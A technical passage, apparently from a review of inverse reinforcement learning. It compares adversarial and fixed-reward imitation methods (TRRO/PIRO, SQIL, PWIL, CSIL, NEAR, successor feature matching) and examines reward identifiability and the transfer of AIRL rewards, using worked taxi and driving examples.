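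f-IRL also learns an explicit reward, and it differentiates a divergence between the expert's and the policy's state distributions with respect to the reward's parameters. Chen's group show that in its basic form, with a state-only reward and forward KL, the gradient is proportional to the likelihood gradient. They conclude that f-IRL, maximum-likelihood IRL and IQ-Learn all maximise the expert's likelihood, with different penalties and parameters. Neither explicit method has a saddle point if one treats the policy as a function of the reward. Maximum-likelihood IRL needs no classifier. Most f-divergences depend on the ratio $d_E/d_\pi$, so a version of f-IRL that minimises one of them has to estimate that ratio, and a classifier is the usual tool.

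These updates look adversarial, since they raise the reward on the expert's steps and lower it on the policy's, and the policy is then trained on the new reward. The reward gradient is the same as in the adversarial game, because once the policy is optimal for the current reward, a small change in the policy has no first-order effect on its objective. But unlike the adversarial game, this method has a single fixed function, $\ell$, to monitor. If the policy is close to optimal, each small reward step should increase $\ell$, and one can check whether it did.

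### A guarantee for every reward update

A gradient gives a direction but not a safe step size, so Chen and colleagues propose trust region reward optimisation (TRRO), which limits the reward update so that the likelihood can't fall. TRRO is a counterpart to TRPO, the algorithm that limits policy updates in GAIL and AIRL.

Let $J(\pi,r)$ be a policy's discounted reward plus its entropy. Up to a constant, the likelihood equals $J(\pi_E,r_\theta)-J(\pi_\theta,r_\theta)$, where $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy. Evaluating this for a new reward requires a new optimal policy. TRRO therefore uses a surrogate that keeps the old policy:

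$$\ell_{\text{old}}(\theta)=J(\pi_E,r_\theta)-J(\pi_{\text{old}},r_\theta).$$

At the current reward, the surrogate and the likelihood have the same value and gradient. Elsewhere the surrogate can overestimate the likelihood, because the new optimal policy earns at least as much as the old one under the new reward. TRRO subtracts a penalty that grows with the difference between the old and new rewards, which turns the surrogate into a lower bound on the likelihood. This bound equals the likelihood at the current reward, so any new reward that raises the bound also raises the likelihood. This general approach is called minorisation-maximisation, or majorisation-minimisation when minimising a loss.

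We can calculate everything in the one-state example. Both rewards start at zero, so the policy is 0.5/0.5. We then raise the first reward by $\epsilon$ and lower the second by $\epsilon$. A penalty of $\epsilon^2/2$ is large enough here to give a valid lower bound, though the published bound for general tasks is more complicated.

| Change $\epsilon$ | Gain according to the surrogate | Lower bound on the gain | Actual gain in log-likelihood |
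|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.40 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| 2 | 0.80 | −1.20 | −0.52 |

The surrogate always increases with the size of the change, even when a bigger change makes the fit worse. The lower bound is highest at $\epsilon=0.4$, which moves the policy to 0.69/0.31 in one update.

Chen's group believe this is the first formal stability guarantee for IRL. The likelihood never falls from one update to the next, provided that the algorithm computes the optimal policy exactly each time, but training isn't guaranteed to reach the best reward. The guarantee also doesn't fully cover their practical algorithm, proximal inverse reward optimisation (PIRO). PIRO runs soft actor-critic, which only approximates the optimal policy, and it replaces the small updates that the theory requires with adaptive step sizes. Neither version uses a classifier, and with exact policies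 there is no saddle point.

Maximising likelihood minimises a forward KL, which is attractive to anyone worried about collapse. But the guarantee's assumption fails if the sampled policy collapses. Suppose the expert splits evenly at a fork and the learned reward correctly favours neither road, but the actor has drifted to 99% left. The soft-optimal policy for that reward would split evenly, so the likelihood is already at its maximum. Yet the gradient computed from the actor's trips raises the reward for going right and lowers it for going left, which makes a correct reward worse. Whether such a method avoids collapse therefore depends, as in AIRL, on how well its reinforcement learning keeps exploring.

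## The case for fixing the target before the policy is trained

Chen and colleagues limit how far the reward can move in each round, but the reward can also be fixed before training. If researchers set the reward, or the statistics that the policy must match, from the demonstrations alone, training the policy becomes ordinary reinforcement learning on a stationary problem. There is no second model to balance, and no changing discriminator to push the policy from one mode to the next. Orsini and colleagues found that an untrained discriminator quickly degrades a cloned policy, and a reward that makes sense from the first step protects against this.

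Several methods claim this advantage. Not all of them keep everything fixed.

### Constant labels

Soft Q imitation learning (SQIL; Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2019) uses fixed rewards instead of learned ones. It gives demonstrated transitions a reward of 1 and the policy's own transitions a reward of 0, stores both in a replay buffer, and draws half of each training batch from each source. It fits $Q(s,a)$ to the reward plus $\gamma V(s')$, so an action that leads back to demonstrated states gains value even in states the expert never visited. Behavioural cloning gives the policy no such incentive to return to demonstrated states.

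The labels never change, but a step that both expert and policy take appears in the batches with both labels. Its average label is

$$\frac{d_E(s,a)}{d_E(s,a)+d_B(s,a)},$$

where $d_B$ is the step's share of the policy's stored experience. This is exactly the output of an ideal discriminator trained on that experience. At the fork where drivers go each way equally often, suppose 99% of the stored trips go left. The average label is then 0.34 for left and 0.98 for right, and both become 0.5 once the stored trips split evenly. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that the effective reward for copying the expert decays in this way, and they use equal halves to keep it from falling below one half. SQIL has no discriminator network, yet its target moves with the policy much as GAIL's does.

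Reddy's group also show that SQIL has the same gradient as behavioural cloning with a squared penalty on the reward that $Q$ implies, except for a term for the value of the initial state. LS-IQ's regression towards +1 and −1 is closely related.

### Scores for closeness to the data

If an expert always takes the same action in a given state, a policy that maximises a reward of 1 for that action and 0 for any other will copy the expert exactly. *Random Expert Distillation* (Wang, Ciliberto and colleagues, 2019) builds a graded version of this reward. It estimates whether a state-action pair belongs to the *support* of the expert's policy, which is the set of pairs the expert can produce.

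They take a network $f$ with random weights, which they never train, and train a second network $\hat f$ to reproduce its outputs on the expert's pairs. The reward is

$$r(s,a)=\exp\big(-\sigma\,\lVert\hat f(s,a)-f(s,a)\rVert^2\big),$$

where $\sigma$ sets how quickly it falls. It is close to 1 where $\hat f$ has practised and should be lower elsewhere. Neither network changes while the policy trains, so this is a frozen reward in the full sense.

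Support does not measure frequency, however. The motorway, the riverside road and the rarely used back street from the earlier example are all in the drivers' support. If all three score about 1, a policy that only takes the motorway earns as much as one that copies the drivers' proportions. AIRL raises the reward for a road that the policy neglects, whereas this reward is fixed. An entropy bonus would encourage variety, but it would push the policy towards taking each road on a third of trips. Wang and colleagues concede that, in the more extreme case where the expert takes every action at least occasionally, unlimited data would make the reward flat. They reply that behavioural cloning would work anyway with so much data.

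*Support-weighted Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) found that the method performs worse with little data. *Coupled Distributional Random Expert Distillation for World Model Online Imitation Learning* (2025) points to another difficulty when the policy starts far from the expert. That paper's remedy is to model the policy's behaviour as well as the expert's, so the target is no longer fixed.

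*Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning* (PWIL; Dadashi, Hussenot and colleagues, 2020) uses distance instead of support. The policy's steps are like piles of earth to be carried into holes, which are the expert's steps. The true Wasserstein distance comes from the plan with the least carrying, but finding that plan requires the whole episode. PWIL therefore uses a greedy plan, which moves each new pile to the nearest hole with room left. Suppose the holes are at positions 0 and 3, and the policy visits 2 and then 4. The greedy plan carries the first pile to 3, a distance of 1, and then has to carry the second to 0, a distance of 4. Its total is 5, while the best plan's is 3. The greedy total can never be lower than the best one, so reducing it to zero would guarantee a match. Each step's reward falls exponentially with the distance its pile is carried.

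PWIL never adjusts this rule to the policy's behaviour, but a step's reward depends on which parts of the demonstrations have already been matched to earlier steps. A taxi that circles a demonstrated block earns a good reward on the first lap and a worse one on the second. This discourages pointless loops, but a policy whose only input is its current position has no information about why the reward fell. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, describes this dependence on history as the trade-off for avoiding the min-max game.

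PWIL also compares every episode with all the demonstrations pooled together. In the example of drivers who pass a tree at position −3 or 3, ignoring distance along the road, an episode at position 3 matches half the demonstration points at distance 0 and the other half at distance 6. An episode that heads for the tree at position 0 matches all of them at distance 3. The average distance is 3 in both cases, but a reward of $e^{-\text{distance}}$ averages 0.50 for the first episode and 0.05 for the second. So the policy should learn to pass on one of the sides the drivers used, but the reward gives it no reason to use both.

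### A reward from a cloned policy

Watson, Huang and Heess (2023), in *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning* (CSIL), clone the expert first and turn the clone into a reward. Let $q$ be the expert's policy, and suppose it is soft-optimal relative to a default policy $p$, which is usually uniform. A temperature $\alpha$ sets how strongly it stays near the default, so $q$ is proportional to $p\,e^{Q/\alpha}$. Rearranging gives

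$$\alpha\log\frac{q(a\mid s)}{p(a\mid s)}=Q(s,a)-V(s)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]-V(s).$$

The right-hand side is the true reward after shaping, with $V$ as the potential. Computing the left-hand side requires only the default and a good clone of the expert. In theory, training on the log-ratio therefore gives the same best policy as training on the true reward.

In the one-state example, the expert chooses between two actions with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. With $\alpha=1$ and a uniform default, the log-ratios are 0.34 and −0.51. These are the rewards that AIRL gave a 0.5/0.5 policy, but CSIL keeps them fixed, whereas AIRL's shrink to zero. To stop the policy from always choosing the first action, CSIL penalises departures from a reference policy, using a second temperature $\beta$.

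| Reference policy | $\beta$ | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1 | 0.70 / 0.30 |
| Uniform | 0.5 | 0.84 / 0.16 |
| The clone | 1 | 0.84 / 0.16 |
| The clone | 0.5 | 0.93 / 0.07 |

Watson and colleagues set $\beta$ below $\alpha$ because the policy would otherwise have nothing to improve on. They use the clone as the reference because training against a uniform reference diverged. In this example, both choices make the policy favour the expert's more common behaviour even more than the expert did, unless the expert's behaviour was evenly split.

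The method also depends on what the clone does in unfamiliar states. Ideally it returns to the default there, which makes the log-ratio zero, so the policy gets more reward by going back to the demonstrations. With ordinary networks, the actions typically drift to the limits of the allowed range instead. Watson's group therefore replaced the last layers with an approximation to a stationary Gaussian process, a model that reverts to its default away from the data. Because the approximation has errors that a policy could exploit, they suggest an optional step that refines the reward during training, in a min-max fashion, on the policy's own experience, though the reward is then no longer fixed. *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026) adapts the method to fine-tuning large robot policies.

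Fixing the reward doesn't remove survival bias either. CSIL's rewards are mostly positive, so it was poorly suited to tasks where a robot should reach a goal and stop, until Watson's group made the rewards negative by subtracting an upper bound. Wang's group also adjusted its reward, adding a penalty for undesirable endings such as car crashes.

### Energy models

An *energy function* gives each point a number that measures how well it fits a data distribution. In *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)*, Diwan, Urain and colleagues (2025) learn one from recorded human motion before any reinforcement learning begins. They add noise to the recordings and train a network so that its gradient points from each noisy sample back to the original. This technique, called denoising score matching, also underlies many image generators. Under their sign convention, the network's output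 is higher for movements closer to the recordings, so it can serve as a reward.

The network learns only where noisy samples land. If the expert is at position 3 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, a policy at 0 is six standard deviations away, where training samples almost never fall. With a standard deviation of 3, the policy is only one standard deviation away, but that much noise blurs the details of the motion. NEAR learns energies for a series of noise levels and starts the policy on the largest. It moves to a smaller level when the average return has risen enough and moves back if the return drops.

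The energy network is frozen, but which version of the reward applies still depends on the policy's progress. Diwan and colleagues report that returns often dropped when the reward switched versions, and that switches late in training made the reward unpredictable. Using one fixed noise level gave similar results for walking and running, but raised the average error for a martial-arts crane pose from 0.94 to 1.38, although the runs varied widely. NEAR also did poorly with a single recorded clip, which is too little data to estimate a distribution. An adversarial baseline was less affected, because a classifier only has to separate two sets of samples.

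| Method | Set from demonstrations | Still changes while the policy trains |
|---|---|---|
| SQIL | Which transitions get a label of 1 | A step's average label |
| Random expert distillation | The whole reward | Nothing |
| PWIL | The holes and the distance measure | A step's reward, depending on earlier steps in the episode |
| CSIL | The log-ratio | Nothing in the basic version; the reward, if refined |
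| NEAR | The energy network | The noise level and a baseline, both based on recent returns |

### Matching successor features

One can also fix a set of statistics and derive the reward from the remaining mismatch. Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching*, return to the idea of matching the expert's discounted feature totals. Let $\phi(s)$ be a list of features of a state. The *successor features* of a policy are the totals it can expect from a given step onwards:

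$$\psi^\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\phi(s_{t+k})\;\Big|\;s_t=s,\,a_t=a\Big].$$

If the reward is a weighted sum $r(s)=w^\top\phi(s)$, then the value of an action is $w^\top\psi^\pi(s,a)$. The policy's expected return is $w^\top\bar\psi^\pi$, where $\bar\psi^\pi$ is the average of the successor features over initial states and the policy's first actions. A single forecast of features therefore gives the policy's return for any weights.

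Now let $\Delta=\bar\psi^E-\bar\psi^\pi$ be the gap between the expert's totals and the policy's. As in the simulated method of moments, a formula gives the adversary's best weights, so no search is necessary. If their length is at most $B$, they are

$$w^*=B\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}.$$

The discriminator has become a subtraction.

The policy's loss is half the squared gap, $L=\frac12\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$. The expert's totals don't depend on the policy's parameters $\mu$, so $\nabla_\mu L=-\Delta^\top\nabla_\mu\bar\psi^\pi$. Applying the standard policy-gradient theorem to each feature gives

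$$-\nabla_\mu L\;\propto\;\Delta^\top\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\mu\log\pi_\mu(a\mid s)\;\psi^\pi(s,a)\big].$$

A small enough ordinary policy-gradient step on the reward $\Delta^\top\phi(s)$ thus reduces the squared gap. The expectation should be over the states the current policy visits, but Jain and colleagues use states from the replay buffer, a common approximation.

In each round, the algorithm runs the policy and stores its experience. It then trains $\psi(s,a)$ towards $\phi(s)+\gamma\,\psi(s',a')$, estimates the gap and updates the policy. The gap estimate relies on the same telescoping identity as IQ-Learn, so it can use stored transitions. The method computes the expert's totals directly from the recorded states and never needs the expert's actions.

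At the fork, let the features be $(1,0)$ on the left road and $(0,1)$ on the right.

| Share going left | Reward on the left | Reward on the right | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | −0.4 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| 70% | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The reward changes with the policy, so large updates can cause mode cycling here too. The advantages over AIRL are that a discriminator that trains too slowly can't leave the reward out of date, and that with fixed features, a single loss shows whether training is progressing.

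This loss also discourages collapse, provided that the features distinguish the modes. With one feature per road, the narrow policy from the earlier example (98% motorway, 1% riverside, 1% back street) has a squared gap of 0.47, while the broad policy with a third on each road has 0.16. But if the only feature is the car's sideways position, a policy that drives into the tree can still have a low loss. Jain's group therefore learn the features during training, so the expert's totals change as well. Features that help to predict the next state worked best. Most of the experiments used deterministic policies, which cannot split their trips at a fork when they always start from the same state.

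When matching succeeds, $\Delta$ is zero and so is the reward for every state. That reward can't be used to train a policy elsewhere or to find out what the drivers valued. Keeping the expert's totals and matching them again after a change may not work either. If the city closes a bridge that the drivers often crossed, no policy can match the number of crossings. The squared gap then trades missing crossings against, say, extra left turns according to the units of the features, not the drivers' own trade-off, which IRL sets out to learn. Jain's group compare their approach to language-model methods that skip the reward model; a later section covers feature matching and frozen rewards for language models.

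### Classification and a few regressions

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) recovers an explicit reward without training a policy by reinforcement learning. It starts from $\log\pi(a\mid s)$, the expert's advantage, which is a shaped version of the true reward. It then chooses the shaped version that satisfies an extra assumption about the true reward.

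The assumption is that the average reward in each state under a reference policy $\mu$ equals a known function $g$, so $\sum_a\mu(a\mid s)\,r(s,a)=g(s)$. In the simplest case, $\mu$ always picks one reference action, such as doing nothing, whose reward is known to be zero. The method then has three steps.

1. Train a classifier to predict the expert's action from the state, and take the logarithm of its probabilities.
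2. Estimate the long-run value of following $\mu$ when each step pays $\log\pi(a\mid s)-g(s)$. This takes repeated regressions of $Q(s,a)$ on $\log\pi(a\mid s)-g(s)+\gamma\sum_{a'}\mu(a'\mid s')\,Q(s',a')$.
3. Compute the reward as $r(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\sum_{a'}\mu(a'\mid s)\,Q(s,a')+g(s)$.

Suppose a taxi driver at junction A can end the shift or drive to junction B. At B the driver can end the shift or take one last fare, after which the shift ends. Ending the shift is the reference action and has a reward of zero. The discount factor is $\gamma=0.9$.

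| Choice | Frequency | $\log\pi$ | $Q$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: drive on | 70% | −0.357 | −0.357 + 0.9 × (−1.609) = −1.805 | −1.805 + 1.204 = −0.601 |
| A: end shift | 30% | −1.204 | −1.204 | 0 |
| B: take fare | 80% | −0.223 | −0.223 | −0.223 + 1.609 = 1.386 |
| B: end shift | 20% | −1.609 | −1.609 | 0 |

Drivers usually continue to B, but the recovered reward for doing so is negative. They dislike the drive and put up with it for the fare. Behavioural cloning would only learn that they continue to B 70% of the time.

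These rewards depend on the assumed value of ending a shift. If it is 1, the rewards for driving on and for the fare become −0.50 and 2.39. We can't tell from choices alone which version is right. The method also assumes that the expert is soft-optimal with a known discount and temperature, and that every action has some chance of occurring in every state. The data must also cover the states and actions that $\mu$ would visit. Rare actions are a particular problem because the logarithm magnifies errors in small probabilities. An action with a true probability of 0.1% has a 37% chance of not appearing in 1,000 visits to a state, in which case its observed log-probability is minus infinity. Clipping the probabilities away from zero prevents this but introduces some bias.

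In simulations with a known true reward, the method improved on DeepPQR, a predecessor that depends on a single reference action. With 200 trajectories and a rarely used reference action, the method's mean squared error was 0.91, compared with 2.60 for DeepPQR. The correlation between its estimated reward and the true reward was still only 0.66, even though the assumption about the reference action was correct. Both methods took their policy estimate from AIRL and discarded AIRL's reward. Any probabilistic classifier could have supplied that estimate, so neither method needed an adversary.

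The published error bound averages over the state-action pairs in the data. It gives no assurance about the reward anywhere else.

### When a fixed score is high in the wrong place

That gap is the main objection to fixing the reward. Without an adversary to correct it, a fixed reward has to be right in advance everywhere the policy might go. *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (Xu and Denil, 2019) uses the term "reward delusions" for high scores, far from the data, that a policy learns to exploit.

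A small version of random expert distillation shows how this can happen. Let $x$ be a driver's distance in metres to the right of the centre line, and suppose the drivers keep to either $x=1$ or $x=2$. Let the random function be $f(x)=x^3$, and let the second model be a straight line. The line $7x-6$ matches $f$ exactly at both positions. The error is $x^3-7x+6=(x-1)(x-2)(x+3)$, which is also zero at $x=-3$, on the wrong side of the road.

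| Position | Reward from $f$ alone | Reward after averaging with a second function |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| −2 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| −3 | 1 | 0.00 |

The rewards use $\sigma=0.1$. In the middle column, driving 3 metres into the oncoming lane earns as much as driving where the drivers do, and more than driving between their two positions. Wang's group acknowledge that points outside the support can have zero error, and they recommend averaging the squared errors of several random functions. The last column adds $x^2$, whose best-fitting line is $3x-2$, and the false peak disappears. But a real state has many more dimensions, and a policy tries millions of steps, so a few random functions may leave other false peaks.

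With an unbounded reward, a policy can earn more in unfamiliar states than in familiar ones. Suppose a CSIL-style clone steers within a range from −1 to 1, and its predictions have a standard deviation of 0.2 on familiar streets. If the reward is the log-ratio of the clone's action density to that of a uniform default, it averages 0.88 per step when the policy samples its actions from the clone. On an unfamiliar street, the network extrapolates badly and predicts a standard deviation of 0.01. The average reward there rises to 3.88, so the policy gains 3 per step by going where the clone's predictions are wrong but have little variance.

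One reply is to switch the reward off where it is unreliable. Xu and Denil worked with rewards learned from human annotations, and they trained a classifier to recognise states like the annotated ones. The reward counts only if the classifier's output exceeds 0.5. Many of the states that the policy visits also resemble the annotated ones, so they treat the policy's states as an unlabelled mixture and correct the loss for the share that they expect to be reliable. The classifier is a milder adversary than AIRL's discriminator, but it keeps training on the policy's new experience, which reintroduces a model that changes along with the policy.

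Pessimism avoids that by restricting the policy instead. *Offline Imitation from Observation via Primal Wasserstein State Occupancy Matching* (2023) learns from a fixed data set and adds two penalties that encourage the agent to stay within the data's support. This suits cases where exploring is dangerous, but it also rules out good unfamiliar routes, including any that the policy would need after a road closure. PWIL also discourages unfamiliar behavior to some extent, because its reward falls with distance from the demonstrations. Its safety therefore depends on the distance measure. If that measure gives little weight to which side of the road a car is on, a car in the oncoming lane counts as close to the demonstrations.

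Watson's group penalise the KL divergence from the clone's action probabilities, and found that this reduced divergence in training. But the penalty applies to unusual actions, not unusual places. Suppose the unfamiliar street is one turn away, and the clone takes that turn with probability 0.001. With $\beta=1$, taking it every time incurs a penalty of $\log 1000\approx 6.9$. Once there, the policy can follow the clone's predictions with no further penalty and collect an extra reward of 3 per step, which exceeds the initial penalty within three steps. A larger $\beta$ delays this, but on a long enough trip the false reward still exceeds the penalty.

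When two roads are equally common, the same penalty preserves variety no better than AIRL's entropy term, because small errors in the reward can outweigh the penalty too.

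## Whether the learned reward works outside the training environment

Once a policy has learned to imitate an expert, the reward is mainly useful for training a new policy when conditions change. Under the new conditions, rewards that fit the demonstrations equally well can lead to different behaviour.

### A locked door

Suppose an agent starts in a cell between two corridors that lead to the same goal. The left corridor has one cell before the goal and the right corridor has two. In each cell the agent can move on, go back or wait. Each step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the goal, with no discounting. The expert always takes the shorter left corridor. After training, somebody locks the door between the left corridor's cell and the goal, so an agent that tries to move on from there stays where it is.

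The table compares three rewards that training could have produced. The state-only reward is −1 in every cell. The advantage is the return from an action minus the best return available in that cell. The last column is the reward IQ-Learn would compute in the favourable case where training has found the expert's true action values $Q$. Here $V$ is the largest of those values in each cell. While the door is open, all three rewards make the left route better than the right one by exactly 1.

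| After the door is locked | State-only reward | Advantage | $Q(s,a)-V(s')$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start → left cell | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Push at the locked door | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Start → first right cell | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Each later step on the right | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Total for going left and pushing nine times | −10 | 0 | −1 |
| Total for the right-hand route | −3 | −1 | −3 |

A new policy trained on the state-only reward takes the right-hand corridor. Under the other two rewards, the best policy goes left and tries forever to go through the locked door, because both rewards still credit the action of moving on from the left cell, which used to lead to the goal.

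Reward shaping causes problems here when the learned reward assigns an action the value of the state it used to lead to. If the reward were instead $-1+V(s')-V(s)$, with $s'$ the cell the agent actually reaches, each push would give a reward of $-1$ and the agent would go right.

The IQ-Learn column also shows how a test of reward accuracy can mislead. The IQ-Learn reward equals the true reward of −1 on every transition that was possible in training, so comparing the two on training data would show no error. The error appears only when the agent pushes at a locked door. Fitting a separate state-only reward to the training values would prevent it. Chen and colleagues note that methods that learn only $Q$ need extra modifications to learn a state-only reward, while PIRO can learn one directly.

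They also argue that explicit rewards, as in PIRO and f-IRL, avoid entanglement with the dynamics. But a reward network that takes the action as an input can still represent the advantage column, so the protection comes from leaving the action out.

Rewards fixed in advance can also fail at the door. Random expert distillation would give a reward close to 1 for each push, because the expert always took that action in that cell. CSIL's log-ratio would give about $\log 3\approx1.1$ if the clone is nearly certain of the action and the default policy chooses evenly among three actions.

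### What behaviour leaves undetermined

Kang states the general result for soft-optimal experts. Two rewards produce the same policy in a given environment if and only if some function $\Phi$ of the state satisfies

$$r_1(s,a)-r_2(s,a)=\Phi(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')\mid s,a].$$

Magnac and Thesmar proved this for econometric models in 2002, and Cao and colleagues proved a version for maximum-entropy agents in 2021. Neither more demonstrations from the same environment nor a better algorithm can remove the ambiguity.

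*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* shows that any reward that fits the expert's policy gives the correct difference in value between any two policies, provided that the dynamics and the discount stay the same. Even $\log\pi(a\mid s)$ works as the reward, so behavioural cloning is enough for comparing policies in the original environment. The exact reward matters when the dynamics or the discount change, or when somebody wants to interpret it. This is why the Danish car-tax simulation that Rawat and Rust describe needs more than a good fit.

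Observing the expert in more than one setting can remove the ambiguity. Suppose a taxi driver can take a local fare now or drive to the airport for a fare one step later, and the shift ends after either. Let $x$ be the immediate payoff of the local fare minus that of driving to the airport, and let $y$ be the value of the airport fare. If the driver is soft-optimal, the log-odds of choosing the local fare are $x-\gamma y$. The table compares a driver who values the airport fare at 1 with one who values it at 0.

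| Setting | Log-odds of local fare | Driver with $x=1$, $y=1$ | Driver with $x=0.1$, $y=0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, $\gamma=0.9$ | $x-0.9y$ | 52% choose local | 52% |
| Stronger discounting, $\gamma=0.5$ | $x-0.5y$ | 62% | 52% |
| $\gamma=0.9$, half of airport trips find no fare | $x-0.45y$ | 63% | 52% |

In the original setting the drivers behave identically. Either of the other settings supplies another equation, which is enough to solve for both $x$ and $y$. This works only if the researcher knows the discounts and transition probabilities, the driver's preferences stay the same, and the change affects the choice in question. For example, the researcher would learn nothing about airport fares from closing a street on the other side of town.

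A reference action can do the same job within one environment. If the driver could also go home from the airport, and we knew that going home was worth zero, we could work out $y$ from the share of drivers who took the airport fare. Kang prefers this approach to AIRL's because it can recover action-dependent rewards and works when actions have random outcomes. For explaining behaviour in the original environment, assuming a value for the reference action is, as Kang describes it, a normalisation that doesn't restrict which preferences the model can express. But the assumed value has to be right if the reward is going to be used elsewhere.

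### AIRL's conditions in practice

AIRL's recovery theorem relies on restrictions instead of extra settings or a reference action. Kang argues that each restriction is necessary.

The true reward has to depend only on the state, which is often unrealistic. For example, taxi drivers may dislike making hard left turns, which are actions. A state-only reward could only capture this by penalising the street after the turn, which would also penalise drivers who reach that street by going straight.

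Each action must also lead to one certain next state. At the ideal solution, AIRL's $f$ should equal $\log\pi(a\mid s)$, which doesn't depend on the next state, but the formula $g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s)$ does. A 2024 variant by Zhan and colleagues replaces $h(s')$ with a learned model's prediction of its average. Kang points out that this makes a good fit possible but still doesn't determine the reward. Suppose one action always leads to state Y, while another leads to X or Z with equal probability. If the error in the learned potential $h$ is 0 in X, 1 in Y and 2 in Z, the average error is 1 after either action, so the expert's choices can't reveal the mistake, even though all three states are linked.

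The requirement that all states be linked can fail in ordinary environments. Suppose an agent must move to a neighbouring square of a grid at every step. If the grid is coloured like a chessboard, each move changes the colour of the agent's square, so no square leads to both colours in one step. As in the earlier three-state circuit, a wrong state-only reward can then fit the demonstrations but fail once the agent is allowed to wait.

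Finally, the expert must be soft-optimal, and training must reach its exact solution. It didn't in the earlier example, where a collapsed policy left the reward far too high on the road it neglected.

Kang's comparison of four families shows how little of a reward each one determines without further assumptions.

| Method | What an ideal solution determines | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| AIRL | The expert's advantage, if outcomes are certain | The split between reward and potential, unless the other conditions hold |
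| GAIL | A policy that matches the expert's occupancy measure | The whole reward |
| IQ-Learn | A policy close to the expert's | Which shaped reward is true; the penalty simply picks one |
| Offline maximum-likelihood IRL | A reward that fits the expert's choices under a learned model of the dynamics | The same ambiguity, unless the form of the reward is restricted |

The offline method has a proven bound on the squared error of its learned reward. The bound is the sum of a term that shrinks in proportion to $N^{-1/2}$, where $N$ is the number of data points, and a term for the error from the learned model. The proof assumes a linear structure in the environment, and Kang notes that it doesn't extend directly to neural networks.

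### The 2024 re-examination

Several groups had reported that AIRL's rewards transferred poorly. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to the reinforcement-learning algorithm those groups used within AIRL. Many had replaced TRPO with soft actor-critic (SAC), which reuses old experience and includes an entropy bonus. The paper compares SAC with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a simpler relative of TRPO that learns only from the current policy's behaviour.

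Researchers learned rewards in simple mazes and on the standard simulated ant, then trained new policies in changed environments. These included mazes with different walls, an ant with disabled legs and an ant with legs twice as long. Across five transfers, with five random seeds each, learning the reward with PPO and training the new policy on it with SAC worked best. In the plots, this combination came close to a policy trained with SAC on the true reward. Rewards learned with SAC did badly whichever algorithm trained the new policy. Yet AIRL with SAC had imitated experts better than AIRL with PPO in separate tests on four other robots, so good imitation doesn't guarantee a useful reward.

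The ant's learned reward was still changing after 4 million steps and took about 9 million to settle. Six versions of the reward saved after that point all gave good results. This is encouraging for AIRL, because Fu and colleagues' disabled ant had earned less than half as much as one trained on the true reward.

The explanation from Zhang's group is less convincing. They derived an extra term in the reward learned with SAC, the average log-probability of the expert's next action, which depends on the training environment. But the derivation pairs an expert who maximises ordinary return with a learner whose values include an entropy bonus. If both include the bonus, as maximum-entropy IRL assumes, the term cancels. It also vanishes if the expert always takes a single best action, because the log-probability is then zero.

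*On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and Zhou, 2024), a follow-up from the same group, instead attributes the problem to the variance of the weights that correct for using old experience, but SAC normally has no such weights. A simpler possible explanation is that SAC adds an entropy bonus to AIRL's reward, which already contains one. The group tried TD3, which reuses old experience without an entropy bonus, but the policy's gradients vanished during imitation, so the trial couldn't distinguish between the two explanations.

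Both papers also propose replacing the condition that all states be linked with a condition on matrix rank. Let $\mathbf P$ be the matrix of transition probabilities between states under the expert's policy, averaged over actions, and let $I$ be the identity matrix. They claim that, as the discount approaches 1, AIRL recovers a state-only reward up to a constant if $\mathbf P-I$ has rank $|\mathcal S|-1$, where $|\mathcal S|$ is the number of states.

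The three-state circuit, in which A and B both lead back to S, is a counterexample. Its matrix has the required rank of 2, but two different state-only rewards explain the same behaviour. The proof fails because it solves the equations only for the case where the two rewards are already equal.

Averaging over actions also discards information that determines whether the reward can be recovered. In an example from the first paper, a middle state leads to each of three states, including itself, a third of the time, and the other two states lead only to themselves. The rank is 1, so Zhang's group conclude that AIRL can't recover the reward. But the matrix is the same whether three separate actions each lead to a different state with certainty or every action leads to one of the three at random, and AIRL can recover the reward in the first case.

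The follow-up uses random matrix theory to argue that the rank condition almost always holds in large environments. In simulations with random transition probabilities and 900 or 2,500 states, all but one of the singular values of $\mathbf P-I$ were close to 1, which satisfies the condition. However, the basic model lets every state lead to every other in a single step, whereas a road junction leads to only a few others. Even when the rank condition holds, it isn't sufficient to ensure that the reward will transfer.

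### Other tests

AIRL had trouble with video games even when the environment stayed the same. *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games* (Tucker, Gleave and Russell, 2018) adapted it to image inputs with 28,224 dimensions, compared with 376 for a simulated humanoid, using eight demonstrations from a trained policy. On the racing game Enduro, the basic version scored zero, the same as random play, while the expert scored over 400. Training the discriminator on more of the policy's past behaviour raised the score a little. The improved policies learned to accelerate and stay on the road, but not to avoid other cars.

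On Catcher, a much simpler game about catching falling blocks, the best versions came close to the expert, and a state-only reward did about as well as an action-dependent one. All of these scores come from policies trained alongside the reward, so they don't measure transfer, but they show that AIRL, at least with the networks and training methods of 2018, could fail to learn a reward worth transferring.

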